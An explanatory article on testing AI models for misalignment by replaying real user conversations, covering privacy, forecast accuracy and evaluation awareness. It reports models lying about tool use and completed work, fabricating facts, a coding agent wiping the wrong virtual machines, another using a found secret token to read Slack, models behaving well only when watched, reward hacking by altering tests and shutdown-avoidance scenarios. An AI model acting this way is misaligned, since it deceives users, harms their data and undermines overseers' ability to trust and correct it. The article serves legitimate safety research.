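# Using real user conversations to test AI models for misalignment: privacy, consent and representativeness

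## What deployment transcripts are and why safety evaluators want them

A deployment transcript is the stored record of a real user's conversation with a released AI model, or of a longer session in which the model works through a task for that user. Companies such as OpenAI keep these records so that users can return to old chats, staff can investigate abuse and, where a user's settings allow it, the company can improve later models. Safety testing is a newer use. In a method called deployment simulation, a developer can have a new model answer recent conversations that people held with an older one, and count how often the new model misbehaves before releasing it.

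The method depends on many real conversations, and people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their families. It therefore raises questions of privacy and consent, as well as the technical question of whether the results are reliable.

### What a transcript contains

The stored record of a chat contains more than the questions and answers shown on screen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks where it came from. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, system messages from OpenAI, and developer messages from whoever built the application. System and developer messages make up what people loosely call the system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as telling the model to act as a shop's help desk. To search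 the web or run code, the model writes a tool call, a message addressed to a program. The program's output enters the conversation as a tool message, and the model continues from there.

Users see only part of a transcript, and may not know that system or developer messages exist. Some models also write out hidden reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of it, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it can contain material that would break the company's policies. The hidden parts are often the useful ones for a safety evaluator. For example, if a model says it looked something up, an evaluator can't tell from the reply whether it did, but can check the list of tool calls.

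Account data accompanies the conversation. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, as well as the IP address, device and general location from which they connect.

How much of this a company keeps, and for how long, varies by product. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation on a personal account stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and the company may train on it unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A temporary chat stays out of the history and is not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat can still draw on what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations, and if the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat under the ordinary settings.

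OpenAI does not train on conversations from work accounts by default, but the employer's administrators can read them, and eligible enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days.

Other companies' software sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software assembles the whole input, so the record can look very different from a chat. A developer can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and there may be no human user. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers. Some customers get approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs and leaves an evaluator with little or nothing to sample.

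Coding agents, programs through which a model edits files and runs commands for a software developer, leave the largest records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had switched on a logging tool. The logs include the developers' prompts, the agents' replies, file edits, shell commands and the output of those commands, and for more than 6,600 sessions they also include the agents' reasoning. There are 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls in total, so an average session has about 13 prompts from the developer and more than 100 tool calls by the agent. Much of such a record is copied from the developer's computer. The record can also exist in more than one place, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default stores each session in plain text on the user's own machine for 30 days.

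### Misbehaviour and how evaluators count it

Misalignment is a gap between what a model does and what the people who build or use it want it to do. Most of what evaluators look for in transcripts is closer to the conduct of an unreliable employee than to the scheming machines the word tends to bring to mind.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracks twenty kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest concern honesty. "Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result and attributing it to a tool. "Claims background work" means telling the user that a task is under way when nothing is running. "Misrepresenting work completion" means reporting a job as done when it isn't.

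Nobody can read several hundred thousand replies, so evaluators use a judge model, a language model prompted to classify whether a response shows a given misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed written instructions for each misbehaviour, to label only the last reply in each conversation. For the honesty categories, they also gave the judge the chain of thought, which was necessary in some cases. For example, the study defines "fabricated facts" as presenting something as true after indicating in the chain of thought that it is not, which can't be detected from the reply alone. Judge models make mistakes, so a published figure is the rate at which the judge flagged replies, which may differ from the rate at which the model misbehaved.

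The misbehaviour rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the number of replies judged, usually scaled to 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. In ChatGPT traffic from March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured these rates for GPT-5.4:

- misrepresenting work completion: 259.1 per 100,000, or about one reply in 390
- lying about tools: 206.8, or about one in 480
- claiming background work: 8.3, or about one in 12,000

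The rate for lying about tools was 65.0 under GPT-5.2, the earlier model the study used for comparison, and roughly tripled in the newer model. A developer would want to know about a change like this before release.

Evaluators want large numbers of transcripts because some misbehaviours are very rare. If a misbehaviour has a true rate of *p* per reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that chance as 95% for a rate of 0.003% and 100,000 replies. With 1,000 replies, it falls to about 3%. A small test set will therefore miss most rare faults unless its writers already knew what to test for.

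### Complaints against traditional evaluations

Traditional evaluations are targeted. The term here covers tests whose prompts are hand-written, synthetic or chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's researchers say that these tests have narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts, and that models can recognise them as tests.

Test suites have narrow coverage because people write them to find faults they have already thought of. Measuring a new kind of misbehaviour takes a new evaluation, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out, and someone has to know which harm to measure. For example, evaluators would probably not have thought in advance to test for GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

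A model's score on unrepresentative prompts cannot be used to estimate how often users will meet a problem. OpenAI maintains a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real traffic because they made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21.0% of the relevant prompts, but the rate in actual use was 63.4 per 100,000 turns, or about 0.06%. A large gap is expected because the prompts are meant to be hard. A perfect score also does not guarantee that the problem stays equally rare in real use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both failed none of the challenging prompts on extremist content, but Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between the two models.

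Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the ability to tell a test from real use, and found that all twelve models examined could do this well above chance. The paper separates this ability from a model's propensity to wonder whether it is in a test and to act on the conclusion, which is harder to measure. The worry is that a model will act on its conclusion. It might behave well because it believes it is being observed, behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities. In each case the test result is no longer evidence about ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give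 a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Real conversations help with all three complaints. They cover the range of people's actual requests in realistic proportions, and they look real to the model because they are. Traditional evaluations are still better for detecting rare and severe dangers, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional evaluations already draw on production traffic and so do not have the recognition problem.

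The evidence on coverage and representativeness comes from a company that holds the data, and Sheahan and Carroll, who work from the same data, acknowledge that outside evaluators generally cannot access it. The complaint that models recognize tests has independent support, since the UK's AI Security Institute was involved in the work on *EvalDetectBench* and the other study came from academic researchers in Montreal.

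### Terms for privacy and consent

Identified data includes a name, an account number or some other label that shows whose it is. De-identified data is what remains after someone removes or replaces the details that point to a person. Data is anonymous in the legal sense if nobody could reasonably work out from it who a person is, which is a stricter standard than de-identification.

In its privacy policy, OpenAI promises to keep "de-identified" information in that form and not to try to reidentify it unless the law requires it to. This promise covers only the company's own conduct and does not show how hard it would be for someone else who obtained the text to reidentify it.

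Under an opt-out arrangement, the company may use a person's conversations until that person objects, while an opt-in arrangement requires the person's agreement first. OpenAI uses opt-out for personal ChatGPT accounts and opt-in for business accounts and the API.

### An invented conversation

The following conversation is invented, as are the people and the town in it. Later sections return to it.

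A hospital pharmacist in Ostley, a town of about 6,000 people with one hospital, asks a chatbot to help her word a complaint to the pharmacy regulator. She writes that a colleague, Daniel Marrick, is taking opioids, and that the stock count has twice come up short after his night shifts. She adds that she is five months pregnant and afraid that if the complaint goes badly, she will lose shifts before her leave starts. The chatbot drafts a letter. She asks whether she has to tell the hospital first or can go straight to the regulator. The chatbot replies that it has checked the current regulation and that she can go straight to the regulator.

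The model had not checked anything. The transcript contains no tool call between the pharmacist's question and the answer, and the model's hidden reasoning includes a note that it is working from memory. A judge model with access to the full record should flag the reply as lying about tools. The advice may be correct, but the pharmacist, who cannot see that record, is about to follow it believing that the model has read the rule.

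This conversation would be useful to an evaluator because the second question depends on the first, the worry about shifts and leave has nothing to do with any test, and the person asking has a lot to lose from a confident wrong answer. Someone writing test prompts would be unlikely to invent it.

The details that make this conversation convincing also expose the two people in it. The pharmacist never gives her name, but she could still be identified after the account data was deleted, because Ostley has one hospital with a handful of pharmacists, and probably only one of them is five months pregnant. Marrick is worse off because his name appears next to an allegation of drug use that may be false, and he never opened an account or saw a consent setting. An engineer could cut the town, the colleague, the opioids and the pregnancy, but that would leave a request for help with a complaint to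 a regulator, which could have come from any test suite and which a model might well take for a test.

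## How recorded conversations are turned into misalignment tests

Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation in five steps. In the first four, they test the unreleased candidate model. In the fifth, after release, they compare the forecast with what happened.

### From a stored conversation to a forecast

Software first removes account identifiers and other identifying details it detects from recent conversations. Evaluators then draw user messages from these conversations at random. Every eligible message is equally likely to be chosen, so longer conversations are more likely to be sampled. For each message drawn, evaluators keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the conversation prefix, and discard the rest.

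The candidate model then writes one reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the live product. It writes only one because the user isn't there to answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The evaluators add anything of interest to their list and freeze the written instructions that define each kind for the judge model. The judge model applies these instructions to the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. If the developer releases the model, the same judge later applies the same instructions to real conversations with it. Without the freeze, a team could bring the forecast and the outcome closer together by adjusting the definitions.

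In the paper's notation, *Y* is the older model, *X* the candidate model, *D_Y* the distribution of prefixes from conversations with *Y*, and *c* a kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is:

*r_c*(*X*→*Y*) = the probability that the judge flags *X*'s reply to a prefix drawn from *D_Y* as an instance of *c*

In *r_c*(*X*→*Y*), model *X* writes the replies and model *Y*'s users supplied the prefixes. The method uses this rate to estimate *r_c*(*X*), the rate once *X* is in real use. If the judge flags *K* of *N* replies, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) rather than *K*/*N*, so that a category with no flags gets a very small forecast instead of zero.

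The pharmacist from Ostley sent two messages, so her conversation could supply two prefixes. Suppose the draw picks the second message, in which she asks whether she has to tell the hospital first. The prefix then contains her account of Marrick and the missing stock, the letter the chatbot drafted, and her question. It leaves out the old model's reply, which falsely claimed to have checked the regulation. The candidate model might now search for the regulation and report what it finds, or admit that it is answering from memory. It might also falsely claim to have checked. If it does, the judge finds no tool call and flags the reply as lying about tools, which raises *K* by one. In a simulation with 200,000 prefixes, this flag would add 0.5 per 100,000 to the forecast.

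The old model wrote the letter in that prefix. In real use, the candidate model would have drafted its own, and the pharmacist might then have asked something else, or nothing. Testers accept this mismatch to keep what a real person wrote.

### Forecasts for four releases

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 came from each of the older models. The data includes only users who allowed their conversations to be used for model improvement, and it excludes business accounts, chats with attachments and some other traffic. The researchers used prefixes from each release to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the next, for a total of 60 forecasts.

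The 40 forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 are better evidence because the team committed to them in a public registry before looking at the outcomes. The team filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, but the team did not produce the forecasts in the main analysis entirely before release. OpenAI calls them "pre-registered" in its public summary and leaves out the revision.

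The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's set of "challenging prompts". In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content under GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the set could not show a change in either direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead was much narrower, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

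Forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible guess will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

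The team had chosen as its primary test a comparison between the simulation's forecasts and the old rates carried over unchanged. The test scored each forecast rate *p* by how improbable it made the observed count (*K* out of *N*), using the negative log-likelihood −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)], where lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p-value 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis that simulating predicts better than assuming no change.

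A few categories account for most of that average. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
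| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted the tripling in lying about tools, which is the kind of warning a developer would most want. But it lost almost exactly as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it gained there, because it predicted a large fall and the rate rose. Calculator hacking, a browser-related behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, accounts for most of the remaining shortfall in accuracy.

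The team originally registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the no-change guess look far worse than it was. Correcting it raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The judge is also less precise for fabricated facts than elsewhere, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published alongside that model.

Where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer to it than the no-change guess in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed less, the simulation came closer in only 3 of 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 resembling GPT-5.2 in many respects and to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when there is little change to detect. This is a problem for developers because they don't know before release which rates will change.

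The second registered test compared the simulation with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. A pass rate on difficult prompts doesn't directly predict how often a model will fail in real use, so the team fitted a straight line for each category, on logarithmic scales, between three earlier models' failures on the prompts and their rates in real use. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, though it is hard to see an alternative with so few releases. The simulation at first appeared to do better in 8 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a programming error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, and the corrected result was 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047). That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after the outcomes were known.

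The median error across all the forecasts is a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size gives a forecast of 15 or 6.7. A developer can use a forecast this accurate to tell whether a fault is common or rare, and often whether it is getting worse, but not to show that a model has improved by 20%.

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 0.003%. A fault at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the team assumed that its audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The audit of real traffic found nothing new. The only support for the team's assumption is one success on the simulated release of GPT-5.1, where the audit would have caught calculator hacking before users encountered it. Calculator hacking was relatively common, and a rarer or better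 hidden fault would be harder to detect.

### Why the replay missed calculator hacking

The simulation would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but its forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies under the previous model to 1.7. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

There are two ways to get such an error. People may have asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they asked GPT-5.2, or the replay may have treated the model differently from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own real conversations. For any category, the ratio between outcome and forecast then splits into two factors:

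*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2)]

The first factor keeps the model and the conversations the same and changes only the environment, so any departure from 1 is environment-fidelity error. The second keeps the model and the environment the same and changes only the prefixes. One factor can be above 1 while the other is below it, in which case they partly cancel.

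The environment caused most of the large errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the software that served real users, and says it has since fixed this. Tools probably contributed too. A replay that handles searches differently from the live product could easily make this misuse of the browser disappear.

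OpenAI treats the finding as good news because it considers engineering faults easier to fix than changes in what people ask. But a low forecast is reassuring only if the replay gives the misbehaviour a fair chance to occur, and this one apparently didn't.

A developer can check for this before release by replaying the older model's conversations with that same model and comparing the resulting rates with those already observed. The GPT-5.6 system card reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. Several errors in the deception group were too large to be noise.

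In the same card, OpenAI also changed the forecast to a comparison between two models. It simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, and GPT-5.5 on the same traffic, so that distortions common to both runs would cancel out. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold, under which about one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, given the experience with GPT-5.4.

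Checking the forecasts afterwards has also proved difficult. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay recent GPT-5.4 conversations and published the estimated rates. By the time the GPT-5.6 card came out, the simulation software had changed too much for the company to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. So far, most of the published forecasts that have been checked against a later outcome are the 20 for GPT-5.4.

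Protecting privacy can introduce errors. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported an apparent increase in fabricated facts but suspected that its de-identification software had caused false flags, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### Test sets built from past failures

Difficult prompts instead show whether a new model still fails where earlier ones did, so engineers would call them a regression set.

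A set of difficult prompts is far more sensitive to the faults it targets. On difficult prompts involving gore, GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable answer 20% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 29% of the time. In the uniform replay of ordinary traffic, the only significant changes in disallowed content were in sexual content and responses on mental health. Both results can be right, because a model may get worse at handling a request that hardly anyone makes, and a random sample will contain too few of those requests to show it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its simulations at about one case in 200,000 messages.

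Another regression set, from OpenAI, uses de-identified conversations in which a user reported a factual error. OpenAI has the new model answer again and counts how often it makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did both less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators can also search real traffic for useful test cases without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method called LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations that are especially useful for safety testing. Because the resulting sample is deliberately skewed, it cannot directly show how often a problem occurs in real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest correcting for the skew afterwards. For example, if evaluators draw medical conversations ten times as often as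 they occur, each flag in a medical conversation should count for a tenth as much. They leave this correction to future versions, and it would not help with dangers that arise only from requests nobody has made yet.

The two kinds of test affect the people in the transcripts differently. Developers can discard a uniform sample and draw a new one for each release, and any one conversation changes the result very little. A regression set is useful because it stays the same, which lets developers compare one model with the next. If a classifier had caught the false claim in the pharmacist's conversation, that conversation would be a good candidate for a regression set, and developers could replay it, including the allegation that Marrick used drugs, through every new model for years.

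### Replaying the work of coding agents

Tool use makes replaying a chat somewhat harder and replaying a coding agent's session much harder. A session can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files, services and the results of earlier calls. Evaluators usually can't recreate all of these conditions exactly. They also can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, because the behavior they are testing for, such as leaking or destroying data, might then cause real harm.

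Williams and colleagues get around this by using a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator generates what the command would have returned. The team tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They included only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code.

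To measure realism, they gave a judge model the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one about half the time. A simulator with no extra information fooled the judge in 11.6% of cases. The team then gave it several kinds of stored context:

- the rest of the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result and a similar command gets a plausible variation
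- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files not yet under version control, in a sealed environment where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services, to see what a request would probably have returned

The original session also lets the simulator reproduce failures such as a brief service outage, which matters because models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. Each addition the team tested helped on its own, and with all of them the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the judge was not easy to fool, but it was a single model from the same company. In the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, which used a newer judge, the figure was 42% to 43%.

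A realistic session can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI says the simulated rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The GPT-5.6 card reports that the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring of their real sessions found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them and wiped three others instead, and uncommitted work may have been lost.

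OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both its new model, Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's did, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. OpenAI treats these figures as a guide to risk inside the company, because its employees and customers use coding agents differently.

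Anthropic has also used coding sessions, monitoring them instead of replaying them. Its automated monitoring of Claude Code transcripts found cover-ups at a rate below one in a million for the final version of its Mythos Preview model. Monitoring doesn't require simulated tools, but the model must already be in use, so it can't be used to catch a problem before the first incident.

The stored context that makes an agent replay convincing is sensitive, often more so than the conversation. Many programmers keep passwords and unfinished work in files outside version control. A database of past tool results carries material from one person's session into the replay of another's, and a simulator with read-only access to company services can still read what they contain. In one of the flagged Astra replays, the model, which was supposed to be investigating duplicate notifications, found a service's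 secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

OpenAI could assemble all this because the code, services and employees were its own. To do the same for customers, it would have to keep copies of their repositories alongside their conversations, and de-identifying a repository is much more work than removing names from a chat. Removing the context protects the customer but pushes the simulator back towards the 11.6% level, where it rarely fooled the judge.

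## How the realism of a test is measured

Researchers use four measures to find out whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. One is the realism win rate, which is how often a judge model mistakes simulated output for a real session. For OpenAI's tool simulator, it was only 11.6% when the simulator had no stored context to draw on. The other three are how often the model under test says it is being tested, how often it reasons about whoever might be checking its work, and how often it labels a conversation as a test when asked. The four measures can give very different results for the same test.

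A test is realistic to the extent that the model taking it can't distinguish it from the real use it represents. Realism therefore depends on which real conversations the test represents and on which model takes it, since a stronger model may notice differences that a weaker one misses. Models sometimes suspect they are being tested while talking to a real person, so even a perfectly realistic test would arouse that suspicion just as often as real use does. Reworded or invented conversations can replace real ones only if they are realistic in this sense.

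### Four measures

The easiest measure to collect is stated awareness, meaning how often a model says that a conversation looks like a test. A judge model reads the replies and the chain of thought and reports the share of transcripts that contain such a remark. This counts only what the model writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a coding model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) more often when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled its reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The model still used type hints more often in the test-like prompts, by 7.0%, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. Because the team trained this behaviour in, the experiment shows that a model can act on recognising a test without saying so, but it doesn't show how often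 ordinary models do this.

Researchers who have a model's weights can look in its internal activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so, though it is hard to know what those signs represent. Heidari and colleagues could separate test prompts from real ones this way in all six open-weight models they studied. But the internal signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing, and in most of the models it did no better than a random direction in the activations. Such a signal may partly reflect formatting, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models recognise tests mostly by their format.

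A model can also reason about oversight without deciding whether it is in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game. In one example, a model told not to use code considers using it anyway, works out that a monitor would see the tool calls, and decides to obey. A search for remarks about testing would miss this reasoning, even though the model's good behaviour depends on being watched.

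Metagaming is still visible only in a model's written chain of thought, where the wording can change during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

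Evaluators can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, rather than rely on the model to mention this unprompted. Nobody knows how well calibrated the answers are. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings fell into two clusters with little in between, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

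They prefer the realism win rate, which replaces the rating with comparisons against many real transcripts. For a test transcript *t* and *N* real transcripts:

*W*(*t*) = (number of pairs in which the judge ranks *t* as the more realistic) / *N*

A score near 50% means the judge does no better than chance, and a score of 0% means it identified the test in every pair. The score also changes more gradually than the ratings, so it can show a small improvement.

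A test's measured realism depends heavily on which model judges it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each model judge tests of itself against the same 20 real chats. The tests were audits made with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and the surrounding software while another responds. Standard audits won 14% of comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5, so win rates from studies with different judges can't be ranked against each other.

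A real transcript does not necessarily score 50% when a judge compares its realism with that of other real transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) compared ten real coding sessions with 30 others, and the ten won only 43% of the time. The same sessions, cut partway through and continued by an auditor model, won 42%, while audits written from scratch won 29%. The continuations look slightly artificial if the benchmark is 50%, but they did about as well as the real sessions they came from. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also the auditor, and a stronger judge might have detected a difference.

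The win rate is high when a judge struggles to find the test after being told that there is one. Even when the rate is low, the model might not have wondered, while working, whether it was being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and detection on request as closer to an upper bound.

### GPT-5.2 in real, replayed and traditional conversations

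Williams and colleagues applied every measure except the win rate to GPT-5.2. They compared real conversations, replays in which GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own traffic, and several traditional evaluations. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 served as the detectors. The figures are percentages of the conversations scored.

| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
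|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |

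Real and replayed conversations match closely partly because they differ only in the last reply, and here the same model wrote both versions of it. The comparison still shows that the replay added nothing conspicuous. The rates of stated awareness differ more, but they correspond to only about 54 real conversations and 21 replayed ones, out of roughly 300,000 each.

It is also partly unsurprising that the detector identified traditional evaluations almost perfectly. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and nobody had tried to disguise AIME, a mathematics competition. Detection matters more for tests of scheming and reward hacking, because their results mean little if the model doesn't treat the situation as real. The detector identified practically all of those too. When it wrongly labelled real conversations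 as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The table also shows that stated awareness is an incomplete measure of realism. The 26.80% for scheming is an average over 15 datasets. One of them, about sabotaging safety research, supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight others, GPT-5.2 never said that it was being tested, so an evaluator who looked only at its remarks would have judged them perfectly realistic. But the detector identified at least 99.66% of the conversations in each of the 15 datasets as tests.

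### Unrealistic environments and implausible tasks

A model may recognise a test because the setting is badly made, such as when a tool returns output that no real program would produce. It may also recognise a test because hardly anybody would make the request. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call the first kind of suspicion environment-driven and the second task-driven.

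Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute showed that a more realistic setting can make ordinary tasks hard to distinguish from real sessions, but that tests for sabotage still look like tests. They built a close imitation of Claude Code and used it to re-create ordinary tasks from their own staff's sessions. Most of the models they asked did worse than chance at identifying the re-creations, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When they used the same imitation to give models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they asked still judged the tests more test-like than real sessions.

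Kissane and colleagues found the same limit. They began with five audits for reward hacking, which here means making a program pass its tests by tampering with them. In each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct program could pass. Audits that the auditor model invented had an average win rate of 4.6% against the lead researcher's own coding sessions. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average rose to 32.8%.

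With the same resources, the win rate stayed near zero in a scenario where a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Rewriting the scenario to make it more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, likewise found that evaluation awareness depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario.

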